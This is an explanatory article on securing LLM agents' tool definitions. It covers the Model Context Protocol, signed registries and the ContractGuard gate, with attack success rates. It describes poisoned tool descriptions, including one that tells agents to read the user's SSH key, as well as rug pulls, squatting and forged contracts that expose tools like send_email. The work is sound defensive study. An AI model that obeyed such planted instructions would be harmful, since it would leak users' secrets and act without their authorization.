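# Signed tool registries and trusted attestation in LLM agent security, and what fails when the attestation is poisoned

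## How agents come to trust tools, and what a signature proves

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which the model pursues a user's goal by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox, query a database or edit a file. The model's only information about each tool is a short written definition, often supplied by a third party, so anyone who can write or alter a definition can influence what the agent does. Signed tool registries are one proposed defence. A trusted party signs a reference copy of each tool's definition, and the software around the model compares every definition it receives with the signed copy. The idea comes from software distribution, where package managers and operating systems have checked signatures for decades. The evidence for agents is much more limited and comes mostly from preprints from 2025 and 2026, several of which used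 small or simulated tests.

The defence also gives attackers a new target. An attacker who controls the signing key, the review or the store of reference copies can make a malicious tool pass the comparison and carry a trusted party's endorsement.

### From tool list to tool call

Much of the recent work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chat program or a code editor. A server is a separate program that offers tools, either on the user's machine or across a network. A component inside the host, called a client, communicates with each server.

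The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with its tool definitions. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each definition has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable specification of the parameters the tool accepts. Optional annotations describe how the tool behaves. The host then places the definitions in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output.

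*MCP Tools* (Beretta, Carlock and Pease) follows one request through the remaining steps. A user types "Summarize all alerts" for a named machine. The model, with the tool list in its context, outputs a structured request to call `get_alerts` with that machine's name as the argument. Some hosts ask the user to approve the call. The client then sends a `tools/call` message, the server runs the function, and the result goes back into the model's context so that the model can write an answer. The model executes nothing itself, and every action passes through the host, so a check there can stop a call the model has already requested.

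A server may add, remove or rewrite tools at any time, and the protocol only recommends that it notify clients that have subscribed to updates. In July the Model Context Protocol (2026) also dropped its opening handshake and its sessions, so older accounts of a "registration phase", in which a host learns a server's tools once at the start, no longer match the standard. Any new listing may contain a definition that differs from the one a user approved.

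A tool's description often starts as a programmer's comment in the code. Beretta and colleagues show a tool written with FastMCP, a Python library for building servers. The programmer writes a function called `add` with the comment "Add two numbers", and the library turns the comment into the tool's description. A model may then read that description without anyone but the programmer having read it first.

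### Documentation that works as instruction

A human developer reads a tool description as documentation and can ignore an odd sentence in it. A language model may follow that sentence as an instruction, because it receives the user's request, the operator's rules, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which parts carry authority. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting text where the model will read it, and the model follows the text as if the user had written it. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the text arrives through an outside source, such as a web page, an email or a tool description. *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2025) describes tool descriptions as input to the model's reasoning and not merely passive metadata.

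Harmless tool descriptions also contain instructions, which can be phrased like those in an attack, so malicious descriptions are hard to filter out. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, built a scanner that flags commands, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine directed the model to a neighbouring tool, as in "Use read_text_file instead".

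A malicious tool description, however, works somewhat differently from a malicious email. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved attack texts that other researchers had written for tool results into tool descriptions. On the model Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these texts succeeded in 0.1% of cases, against 41.8% for texts written for descriptions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool result gets more attention because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description sits among dozens of others. An effective description therefore needs a trigger, an action and an excuse. One of their examples tells the agent that before any file operation it must read the user's private SSH key (a login credential) as a security check. This acts as a standing rule, so when the user later asks for a new file, the agent reads the key with a legitimate file tool. Restricting what the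 malicious tool may do would not have helped, because that tool never runs.

### Poisoning, rug pulls and squatting

Tool poisoning means putting malicious instructions or false claims into a tool's definition. Jamshidi and colleagues give the example of a file summarizer with an instruction in its description for the agent to first include the contents of the user's SSH key.

A rug pull is a change to a tool after someone has approved it. For example, someone might approve a database tool with "read-only queries" in its description, and the description might later change to "read/write queries".

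Tool squatting means offering a tool under a name or description copied from a trusted one. For example, a second server might advertise its own `search` tool to get queries the agent meant for the first server's. MCP allows this because tool names need only be unique within one server. Its documentation recommends that hosts distinguish colliding names, for instance with a prefix, and warns them not to rely on the server's self-declared name to do so. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, 14 of the 45 scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name. Pydantic AI, one of the tested frameworks, rejects duplicate names when it loads the tools, so it blocked those attacks without examining the descriptions.

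The best-documented rug pull is MCPoison, a vulnerability that Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor read a configuration file in each project that listed MCP servers and the command for starting each one, and it asked the user to approve each new entry. An attacker with write access to a shared project could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command with one that opened remote access to the colleague's machine. Cursor ran the new command without asking for approval again, and did so every time the colleague opened the project.

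The flaw arose because Cursor attached the approval to the entry's name and never checked whether the command or its arguments had changed. Charikov and colleagues reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In the researchers' tests of that version, even adding a space triggered a new approval prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. The security company Tenable lists a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 for MCPoison and no exploitation before the disclosure.

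*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) classifies MCPoison as a rug pull. The label fits, though the attacker changed the command that starts the server and did not need to change the tool descriptions. A defence that monitored only the descriptions would have missed the attack.

### How often poisoned descriptions succeed

MCPTox, by Wang and colleagues, was the first large measurement of tool poisoning. It ran 1,348 poisoned test cases, built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, on 20 model settings. An attack counted as successful if the model issued a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the hidden instruction. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases, and most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model overlooked the instruction. More capable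 models were often more vulnerable. Turning on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran more recent tests in July 2026 on 18 models, through eleven agent frameworks and one bare model interface. The overall success rate was 22.9%, ranging from 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The drop from 36.5% to 22.9% does not establish a trend, because the attacks, the models and the definition of success all differ. Wang and colleagues counted calls that a model proposed, while Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack only if the framework dispatched the call or their own server received traffic. They confirmed that the planted secret had arrived in 12.1% of the successes.

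The spread between models is more informative. The three newest Anthropic models in the test stayed below 2%, while Mistral Large 3 reached 43.7%, twice the rate of its predecessor. Capability no longer predicts vulnerability in any simple way. The low rates should be read with some caution, because the scenarios derive from published techniques and, as Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge, similar attacks may have appeared in a model's training data.

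Attack success also depends heavily on how well the attack text suits the tools. Sambrook and Sovio ran the MCPTox templates on three models with openly available weights, 60 trials each, and recorded success rates between 36.7% and 48.3%. When they rewrote the same templates to target document-signing tools, the rates fell to between 3.1% and 9.4%. Three poisoned descriptions they wrote by hand for signing tools succeeded in 9 of 9 trials on one model, 8 of 9 on another and none of 9 on the third. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but a low score on a standard benchmark is clearly limited evidence that a model will resist an attacker who tailors the text.

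The 2026 study's most important finding for this subject is that none of the frameworks validates tool descriptions or compares them from one listing to the next. Shaikh and Montaruli found this by inspecting the code. The resistance they observed came from the models, apart from a few unintended effects of design, such as Pydantic AI's refusal of duplicate names.

### Hashes, signatures and the parties behind them

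Detecting a change is the easier part of the problem, and it is usually done with a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same input always produces the same value, but changing even one character produces a completely different one. Nobody has found two inputs that share a SHA-256 value. A host can therefore store the hash of each tool definition when it is approved and recompute it every time the tool is listed again. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend this as part of a minimal defence. A hash over the whole configuration entry, including the command, would have exposed the swap in MCPoison.

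A stored hash has two weaknesses. It records the first definition the host received, so a tool that was malicious from the start keeps matching. And since anyone can compute a hash, an attacker who can overwrite both the definition and the stored hash can change the tool without causing a mismatch.

Digital signatures address the second weakness. A signer generates two linked keys, a private key *sk* that stays secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have. The signer signs a message *m* by computing a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns yes only if the signature matches both that exact message and that key. Producing a valid signature for a new message is impractical without the private key. A signed definition can travel through an untrusted network or sit in an untrusted store because any alteration makes verification fail. The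 host needs only an authentic copy of the public key to check it.

An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party about a tool. In this field it is usually a reference contract, which is the trusted, signed copy of a tool's definition together with machine-readable claims, such as what the tool changes and what authorization it requires. A registry is a service or store that lists tools, records who published them and supplies their definitions. The registry's operator may sign the entries or only pass on the publishers' signatures, and that choice affects who has to be trusted.

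The host must hold a list of public keys that it accepts without further proof. This list, together with the roles each key may play, is the trust root. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a scheme for MCP servers in which each key is listed with the levels of data sensitivity its owner may vouch for. A valid signature is still rejected if the key lacks authority for the level claimed. The term "root of trust" is broader and refers to the component whose correctness all the other checks assume but cannot test. Metere explicitly assumes that the host and its locked list of keys are sound. If an attacker added a key to that list, every later check would still run correctly but would provide no protection.

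### Who said it, has it changed, and is it true

When a tool arrives with a valid signature, it is easy to confuse three questions: who made the signed statement, whether it has changed since, and whether it is true. Suppose a company called Acme signs a contract saying that a tool named `query_orders` reads customer orders and changes nothing.

Verification ties the contract to a private key. Tying that key to Acme depends on the trust root, or on whoever checked Acme's identity before adding its key. Knowing who the author is also isn't a reason to rely on them. Metere illustrates this with website certificates, since even `evil.example` can have a valid one.

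A valid signature shows that the contract matches, byte for byte, what the signer signed. Anything Acme left out of the signed text may have changed since, as the start command did in MCPoison. A signature also doesn't detect changes made before signing, so if someone altered the contract after Acme's reviewers read it but before Acme signed it, the signature protects the altered version.

A signature cannot answer the third question. If the code behind `query_orders` deletes records, the contract still verifies, whether Acme lied or made a mistake. Designers of these systems generally accept this limit. Jamshidi and colleagues sign tool descriptions to protect their integrity, then have a second language model check them for hidden instructions, which would be unnecessary if a signature showed that the content was safe. Metere writes that his scheme does not stop an admitted server from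 misbehaving within the tools it is allowed to offer.

A signature check therefore catches each of the three attacks only under certain conditions. It catches a rug pull when the change affects signed text and the attacker cannot sign the new version. It catches squatting only if the host knows which signer to expect for a given tool, since a squatter can sign a copied definition with its own valid key. It catches poisoning if an outsider inserts the instructions after signing, but not if they were already present when the signer applied the key.

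Even the first two answers assume that the key is safe. A thief who copies Acme's private key can sign anything in Acme's name. Storing the key in dedicated hardware that never releases it prevents copying, but does not settle who can make the hardware sign. Sambrook and Sovio tested this with agents that had access to such a keystore, emulated in software for the main experiments. With the surrounding checks switched off, text planted in the material the agents read led them to sign a document of the attacker's choosing in 16 of 72 trials. The signatures were genuine and the key never left its store, but the operator had intended none of them. The agents had been prompted to follow all instructions, which probably exaggerates the danger, but at any rate of success, the attack shows that a genuine signature from a protected key does not prove the operator meant to sign.

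"Attestation" can also mean hardware attestation, in which a processor or security chip signs a hash of the code a machine has loaded, giving a remote party evidence of what is running there. A signed tool contract is evidence only of what a signer claims about a tool, and the server that answers the call may be running something else.

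## How signed reference contracts protect a gate

A signed reference copy of a tool's definition offers protection only if software compares it with the tool's current definition and acts on the result. The simplest response is to refuse any tool whose definition has changed. A more ambitious design adds a gate, which is code outside the model that decides which tools the model may see or call. The gate bases its decisions on the machine-readable claims in each tool's contract, so attackers have a reason to forge those claims.

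Independent researchers Iyer and Babu introduced Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), a gate that hides dangerous tools until the task needs them, in the preprint *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026). In a later preprint, *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026), they showed how an attacker can defeat RACG by forging contracts. They proposed ContractGuard, which checks contracts against signed references before the gate reads them.

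### Hiding tools instead of judging calls

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize a message. An ordinary agent's tool list includes tools for sending, forwarding and deleting email, though the task needs none of them. If the message contains an instruction to forward the thread to a stranger, only the model's refusal can prevent it. RACG leaves those tools off the list, so even a model that tries to obey the instruction has no tool to do it with. The host must also reject calls to any tool outside the current list, because a model could otherwise call a hidden tool by name. RACG assumes the host does this.

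Under the principle of least privilege, an old idea in computer security, a program should hold only the authority its current task requires. If it holds more, it can become a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing powers it holds for someone else. An LLM agent that reads strangers' emails and also has a tool for sending money is clearly at risk of this.

### The contract

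An RACG contract has six parts:

*t* = (*d*, *R*, *E*, *c*, *ρ*, *α*)

The description *d* is the plain-language text. The preconditions *R* are the facts that must be available before the tool can run, and the effects *E* are the facts that running it makes available. The cost *c* is 1 for every tool in the experiments. The risk level *ρ* is low, medium or high. The last part, *α*, lists the authorizations that a medium- or high-risk tool requires.

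RACG represents a task's progress as a set of facts, called the state *s*. Each fact is only a name, such as `event_id` or `email_sent`. A tool can run when all its preconditions *R* are in the state (*R* ⊆ *s*), and running it adds its effects *E*, making the new state *s* ∪ *E*. The task is complete when the state contains the goal.

Iyer and Babu assigned each tool a risk level based on what it does rather than its name. Reading and searching are low-risk. Changes that a user can reverse, such as moving a file, are medium-risk. Actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or transfer value, such as sending email, deleting files and paying money, are high-risk. Two annotators labelled the tools separately and settled disagreements by taking the higher level.

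Authorizations are also facts in the state. For example, `send_email` requires `recipient_confirmed`. To prevent an email containing the words "recipient confirmed" from creating that fact, RACG divides tools into trusted producers, such as a step in which the user confirms something, and content producers, which copy outside text into the state. Only trusted producers may create authorizations. The benchmark applies this rule rather generously by treating `read_email` as a trusted producer that supplies `deletion_approved`, so a deletion can count as approved once the agent has read the message.

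### The cheapest path, then the authorization check

RACG first searches for the lowest-cost sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, then checks whether the next tool in that sequence has the required authorization.

The search comes from Causal Minimal Tool Filtering (CMTF), an earlier method described in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026). Babu and Iyer borrowed it from classical planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a chain of actions whose effects satisfy one another's preconditions. For the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", the tool `update_event` needs an event identifier that the agent lacks. CMTF therefore first shows the agent only `search_events`, which produces the identifier, and shows `update_event` one step later. It never shows the tools for creating and deleting events, although they also concern the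 calendar.

CMTF treats all tools as equally safe. RACG adds a penalty for risk, so the score of a path *π* is

score(*π*) = Σ *c* + *λ* Σ risk(*ρ*),

where both sums run over the tools on the path. The risk value is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high, and *λ* is a number the operator chooses, by default 2. A high-risk tool therefore adds 8 to a path's score, as much as eight ordinary steps. The ContractGuard paper describes a slightly milder rule, under which the penalty applies only if the tool's authorization would still be missing when its turn came.

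After choosing a path, RACG checks the first tool on it. A low-risk tool becomes visible immediately. A medium- or high-risk tool becomes visible only if the state contains all the authorizations it requires (*α* ⊆ *s*). If one is missing, RACG shows a low-risk tool that can establish it, such as a confirmation step. If no trusted tool can establish it, RACG shows no risky tool and requests outside intervention.

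Take the request to summarize an email, and assume that the agent has already located the message. The tools `read_email` and `summarize_email` cost 1 each and carry no risk penalty, so the path through them scores 2. RACG first shows only `read_email`, then only `summarize_email`. The effect of `send_email` is `email_sent`, which contributes nothing to a summary, so that tool lies on no useful path and stays hidden throughout. (The version in the benchmark begins with a search for the message and has three steps.)

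If the user instead asks the agent to answer the email and send the reply, `send_email` is on the path. It stays hidden until `recipient_confirmed` is in the state.

Iyer and Babu tested RACG on the RiskGate benchmark, which has 100 synthetic tools for calendars, email, files and unrelated distractor tasks. They wrote 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looks attractive before anyone has authorized it. They ran each task with three phrasings of a planted malicious instruction, for 240 attack trials. The agent was a simple program that obeyed the planted instruction whenever the tool named in it was visible. They measured the injection success rate (ISR), the share of attack trials in which the agent calls the dangerous tool the attacker targeted.

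The ISR was 1.00 with every tool visible, and it stayed at 1.00 when only the ten tools that best matched the request were shown. Showing only the tools whose preconditions were met lowered it to 0.75. CMTF lowered it to 0.25 and RACG to 0.00. Every method completed all the legitimate tasks. CMTF's 0.25 has no meaning outside the benchmark, because it reflects the 20 tasks out of 80 in which Iyer and Babu had built a dangerous shortcut.

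Iyer and Babu also let the planted text create the missing authorization directly. RACG's ISR then rose to 0.25, the same as with no authorization check. The gate worked only when the attacker could not influence the facts it relied on.

### Who writes the contracts

An ordinary MCP definition doesn't list preconditions, effects or required authorizations. Someone has to supply these for every tool and revise them whenever a tool changes.

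Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, tried to automate contract writing by having a language model propose each tool's preconditions, effects and risk level. The evidence given to the model ranged from the tool's name alone to full documentation with execution traces, which record the state before and after a call. A further step converted the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary, because a path search fails if one contract uses `event_id` and another uses "event identifier".

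Contracts inferred from traces were more reliable than those inferred from documentation alone. Several models inferred from the documentation that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed one specific identifier. With contracts Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation, the filter showed the correct next tool in 84.1% of steps. With contracts inferred from traces, or from traces and documentation together, it did so in every step. In a further test on 102 tasks, agents completed 98.0% of tasks with the combined contracts and 99.0% with the hand-written ones.

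The risk labels were much less accurate. Averaged across models, 63% were correct when the model had only the tool's name, and 67% when it also had the description, schema or documentation. The best combination of model and evidence reproduced 77% of contracts exactly. The high completion rate doesn't measure the damage from wrong risk labels, because the filter in that test, CMTF, ignores risk. Contract2Tool also doesn't infer authorizations. Babu and Iyer recommend keeping people in the review, above all for tools that send, delete or share.

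Signing would not correct these errors. If a reviewer signs a contract that labels a payment tool as low-risk, every later comparison will confirm the wrong label.

### Forging a shortcut

The gate has no information about a tool beyond its contract. An attacker who can edit contracts can therefore make a dangerous tool visible without first persuading the model of anything. In the summary example, the attacker changes three fields of `send_email`:

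| Field | Honest contract | Forged contract |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions *R* | a draft to send | only facts in the starting state |
| Effects *E* | `email_sent` | `email_sent` and `summary_ready` |
| Cost *c* | 1 | 1 |
| Risk *ρ* | high | low |
| Authorization *α* | `recipient_confirmed` | `recipient_confirmed` (no longer checked) |

According to the forged contract, `send_email` can run immediately and produces the summary by itself. The low-risk label removes the penalty. The lowest path weight falls from 2 to 1, and the only tool on that path is `send_email`. The authorization check doesn't apply to low-risk tools, so RACG makes `send_email` visible at the first step. If the agent then reads an instruction to send the thread to the attacker, it has the tool to do so.

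If the attacker changes only the risk label, the tool is labeled harmless, but its effect is still `email_sent`, and no path to a summary includes it. The gate never reaches the authorization check for that tool, so weakening the check achieves nothing. Emptying the list of required authorizations fails for the same reason.

The full attack in this example also requires forging the risk label. If the attacker forged the preconditions and effects but left the risk at high, running `send_email` straight away would score 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, and the honest path would score better.

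Raising *λ* does not stop the shortcut attack. It increases the penalty for tools labeled dangerous, but the penalty for a tool labeled low-risk is *λ* × 0, which is zero for any *λ*. Iyer and Babu tried values up to 100, and the attack succeeded every time.

### ContractGuard, level by level

ContractGuard sits between the registry that supplies the contracts and the gate that reads them. It has three mechanisms, and Iyer and Babu number its configurations from level 0, which uses none of them, to level 3, which uses all three.

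Level 1 checks who signed the contract. If the signer isn't trusted, ContractGuard replaces the presented contract with the tool's reference contract. If no reference exists, it drops the tool. In the summary example, the forged `send_email` contract has the attacker's signature, so the gate receives the reference version, the shortest path returns to length 2, and the tool is no longer visible.

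A trusted signer can still sign a bad contract. In the attack Iyer and Babu call signed over-scoping, a harmless-looking tool with a valid signer lists among its effects an authorization it has no right to grant. For example, a search tool might list `external_approved`, the fact that unlocks sharing with outsiders. Running the search would then open the gate for the sharing tool. Level 1 lets this through because it checks only the signer.

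At Level 2, ContractGuard therefore compares the preconditions, effects, risk and authorizations of every tool that has a reference contract against that reference, and restores any that differ. This removes the search tool's extra effect and keeps the sharing tool hidden.

Level 3 deals with tools whose contract is correct but whose behaviour isn't. Suppose the search tool's output at run time includes `external_approved`, an authorization its contract doesn't declare. Inspecting the contract couldn't reveal this, so ContractGuard compares the actual output with the effects in the reference contract. It adds to the state only the facts that appear in both, which excludes the authorization.

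Level 2 restores four of the six fields, leaving out the description and the cost. The attacks in MCPTox hid their instructions in the description. A trusted signer's contract could have four correct fields and a poisoned description, and ContractGuard would pass that description to the model whenever the gate made the tool visible. Omitting the cost is harmless in the benchmark, where every tool costs 1, but where costs vary, a forged cost could change which path is cheapest.

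### Assumption 1 and what follows from it

Everything above depends on Iyer and Babu's Assumption 1, which states that ContractGuard can consult a signed reference contract, called the attestation, for each tool it knows, and that an attacker can "neither forge a trusted signer's signature nor alter the attestation". The signed references are therefore the root of trust, and if the assumption fails, ContractGuard "restores" whatever values the attacker chose.

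Given the assumption, Iyer and Babu derive three properties, which they call design invariants because they hold for the symbolic model and not for running software in general:

- From level 1, every tool the gate reads either has a reference contract or comes from a trusted signer.
- From level 2, the preconditions, effects, risk and authorizations of every known tool equal those in its reference contract.
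- At level 3, a tool can add to the state only facts that its reference contract lists as effects.

The treatment of new tools is unclear. The level 1 property allows a tool without a reference contract if a trusted signer signed it, but in their argument for that property, Iyer and Babu say ContractGuard drops every such tool. An implementer would have to choose whether to accept these tools. Level 2 has nothing to compare a new tool with, so accepting one means relying on the signer alone.

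### What the attacks achieved

Iyer and Babu reused the RiskGate tools and the same fully obedient agent, and chose eight high-risk tools as targets. The table gives the ISR for each type of attack. The combined attack adds a false authorization to a trusted signer's contract and also produces it at run time.

| Attack | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged shortcut | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
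| Signed over-scoping | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Undeclared effect at run time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Over-scoping and undeclared effect combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Lower risk label only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Empty authorization list only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An attacker who knows which level is running will avoid attacks that it stops, so Iyer and Babu also tested an adaptive attacker that could combine changes freely. For each target, it could choose a trusted or an untrusted signer, forge or leave alone each of the four contract fields, add a false authorization through another tool in either of two ways, both, or neither, and inject its instruction at one of two moments. That makes 2 × 2⁴ × 4 × 2 = 256 configurations per target, or 2,048 across the eight targets.

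After subtracting cases in which the agent would have reached the tool legitimately without an attack, the worst-case ISR was 1.00 at levels 0, 1 and 2, and 0.00 at level 3. The search stopped on each target as soon as an attack worked, so it needed only 30 configurations to finish all eight targets at levels 0 and 1, and 44 at level 2. At level 3, it tried 1,794 configurations without success. It tried all 256 configurations on seven targets and stopped early on the eighth, `transfer_funds`, because that target's task allowed a legitimate payment.

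The adaptive attacker also found a flaw in an earlier version of ContractGuard, where level 2 checked only whether a tool's effects included authorizations it had no right to grant. The attacker kept a trusted signer, picked a dangerous tool that the task needed, and emptied its list of required authorizations. The signer was acceptable and the effects were unchanged, so the contract passed and the gate showed the tool without confirmation. Iyer and Babu then extended level 2 to all four fields.

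With real digital signatures, an outsider could not have done this, because the edited contract would fail verification. But in the benchmark, the signer is just a label attached to the contract, and level 1 checks only that label. The successful attacks at level 1 are best read as cases in which the trusted signer signs a bad contract, through error, deceit or misuse of its key. Level 2 can help only if the reference contract came from a separate source, such as an earlier review. If the same signer can replace both the contract and the reference, comparing them will not detect the change.

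Finally, Iyer and Babu replaced the obedient program with six hosted models: Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, and Amazon's Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite. Each cell in their results covers 24 trials, with three phrasings for each of eight targets. At level 0 the forged shortcut succeeded in every trial on every model. Undeclared run-time effects had an ISR of 0.88, because seven of the eight targets counted as successes and the eighth, `transfer_funds`, was again legitimately available. At level 3 both success rates were 0.00 for all six models.

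The count of seven seems inconsistent with another part of the study, which limited the same attack to three targets on the grounds that the other five had an honest route to authorization. The two parts may have used different tasks, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

All six models here match the obedient program to two decimal places because RACG normally shows the model a single tool. Under attack that tool is the attacker's, so any call the model makes is to the wrong tool. The scores therefore don't measure how easily the models can be fooled. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, models differed enormously in their resistance to poisoned descriptions. The runs do confirm that the software removes a tool from a real model's list as intended.

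### Why relabelling scores 0.00 in one test and 0.25 in another

In the table above, lowering the risk label or emptying the authorization list never succeeds. Another test in the same paper, run without ContractGuard, averaged results over the eight targets. Changing only the risk label or only the authorization list scored 0.25. Changing only the preconditions or only the effects scored 0.00, but changing both together scored 1.00.

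Iyer and Babu don't directly explain the gap between 0.00 and 0.25, but their account of the gate suggests an answer. They write that relabelling is insufficient "unless *t** is already on the causal path", where *t** is the attacker's target. The trials that scored 0.00 used targets that the task didn't need. An average of 0.25 over eight targets means two successes, presumably on targets that the task did need. In the request to reply to an email and send the answer, `send_email` is already the last tool on the path, and only the missing confirmation keeps it hidden. A false low-risk label removes the need for that confirmation.

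This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that the gate's security depends on preconditions and effects and that the risk label is secondary. The conclusion holds for tools that have no part in the current task. But people use agents to send messages, share files and make payments, and in those cases the dangerous tool is part of the task from the start. The earlier version of ContractGuard had a flaw of this kind.

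The score of 1.00 for preconditions and effects together is also hard to reconcile with the published rules. A forged tool still labelled high-risk should have needed its authorization. The gate could sometimes have established that authorization by showing a confirmation tool first. But three of the eight targets have no honest tool that can establish theirs, and RACG is supposed to keep those targets hidden. The score would make sense if the test had also lowered the risk label, as the full shortcut attack does, but Iyer and Babu describe the test as changing only the two fields. A defender would do well to protect the risk label as well as preconditions and effects.

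### How strong the evidence is

Iyer and Babu wrote the tools, the tasks, the attacks and the defence. All tool outputs in RiskGate are prepared in advance, and a "fact" is a word in a set. The RACG paper says its most important gap is that it has no evaluation on an independent benchmark, such as AgentDojo or ToolEmu. The ContractGuard paper argues that those benchmarks wouldn't apply, because they treat tool metadata as trustworthy and contain no gate that reads contracts. That is a fair reason to build a new benchmark, but the results still lack outside confirmation.

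The zero at level 3 follows largely from the construction. Level 2 replaces the four fields that steer the gate with their reference values, and level 3 also keeps undeclared facts out of the state. The gate then has the same information as it would without an attack, so it has to make the same decisions. Running all the configurations checks that the code implements this correctly, which is useful because an earlier version had a flaw. The runs don't measure how often a deployed system would stop a real attacker, who isn't limited to the listed fields and moves.

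ContractGuard had no side effects on honest contracts in this test because they were identical to their references, which left it nothing to correct. At every level, the agents completed all legitimate tasks, the average token count stayed at 1,350, and ContractGuard dropped no tools. Real tools change often, however. If a publisher added a legitimate new precondition, ContractGuard would restore the old list until someone updated the reference, and the gate would plan with an outdated contract in the meantime. The study doesn't measure how often that would happen or how much reviewing it would take to prevent it.

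Iyer and Babu assume a signing infrastructure but don't build one. Their work includes no keys, stored signatures or procedure for replacing a reference, and the benchmark doesn't count the time the checks would take.

A more serious limit of Level 3, which Iyer and Babu acknowledge, is that it inspects a tool's output only after the tool has run. If a tool with an honest-looking contract secretly emails a file to an attacker, ContractGuard can prevent the next dangerous step by keeping a false authorization out of the state, but it cannot recall the email. For irreversible actions, Iyer and Babu recommend controls that work before the tool takes effect, such as a trial run, a sandbox that restricts what the tool can reach, or a person's confirmation.

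Even if every contract is honest, RACG doesn't check the address or content of an email once `send_email` is visible. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found the same gap in LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three can limit which tools an agent has, but none by default checks each call with its actual values and blocks it when authorization is missing.

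RACG also needs the user's request expressed as a precise goal, such as `summary_ready`. Babu and Shukla point out in *GIST-CMTF* that a request like "take care of this email" could correspond to several goals. If the software chooses `email_sent` when the user wanted a summary, the gate will treat `send_email` as necessary, and comparing the tool's contract with a signed reference won't reveal the mistake.

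## What a signed tool definition contains and how it is checked

ContractGuard depends on a signed reference contract for every tool, but Iyer and Babu don't specify what the signed document contains or how a host should verify it. MCP offers no format to copy. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, traces rug pulls to the lack of any integrity check on tool definitions. Each proposed defence therefore chooses its own fields. A fairly complete document for `query_orders`, Acme's order-lookup tool, might look like this:

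```json
{
  "tool": "acme.example/query_orders",
  "server": "https://tools.acme.example/mcp",
  "version": 4,
  "description": "Reads a customer's orders.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"customer_id": {"type": "string"}}
  },
  "effects": ["orders_found"],
  "risk": "low",
  "permissions": ["orders:read"],
  "signer": "acme-key-2",
  "valid_from": "2026-10-01",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-31",
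  "code_digest": "sha256:9f2c..."
}
```

Acme signs the whole document and sends the signature alongside it. If a design signs only some of these fields, an attacker will target the unsigned ones.

### What each field protects

Without a signed identity, an attacker could take Acme's genuine contract for `query_orders`, which lists harmless effects and low risk, and attach it to a tool that deletes orders. The tool's name alone is a weak identity because a squatter can copy it. *MCPGuard* (2025) warns that the client may then call the wrong tool. The example therefore puts the publisher's domain in front of the name. It also includes the server's address, since one of the rug pulls in *MCP-38* redirects a tool from a trusted domain to the attacker's server. For a server on the user's machine, the equivalent is the start command, which the MCPoison attacker replaced.

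The version number has to be inside the signed text too. If it were only a label next to the document, an attacker could relabel a copy of version 3 as version 5.

An unsigned description lets anyone who can alter the listing insert instructions for the model. The parameter schema needs the same protection because the model reads its text too. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes "full schema poisoning", in which the attacker writes instructions into the explanations of individual parameters and so influences the values the model fills in. A signature over the description alone would not detect this, and neither would ContractGuard, because the six-part contract it checks has no schema.

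A gate such as RACG uses the claimed effects and the risk level, and the forged shortcut works by changing them. Permissions determine what the tool can access. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposed security extension for MCP, expresses permissions as OAuth scopes. OAuth is a standard for granting limited access to a service without sharing a password, and a scope is one named permission, such as `orders:read`. If the signature didn't cover the scopes, an attacker could add `orders:write` after the user had agreed to read access.

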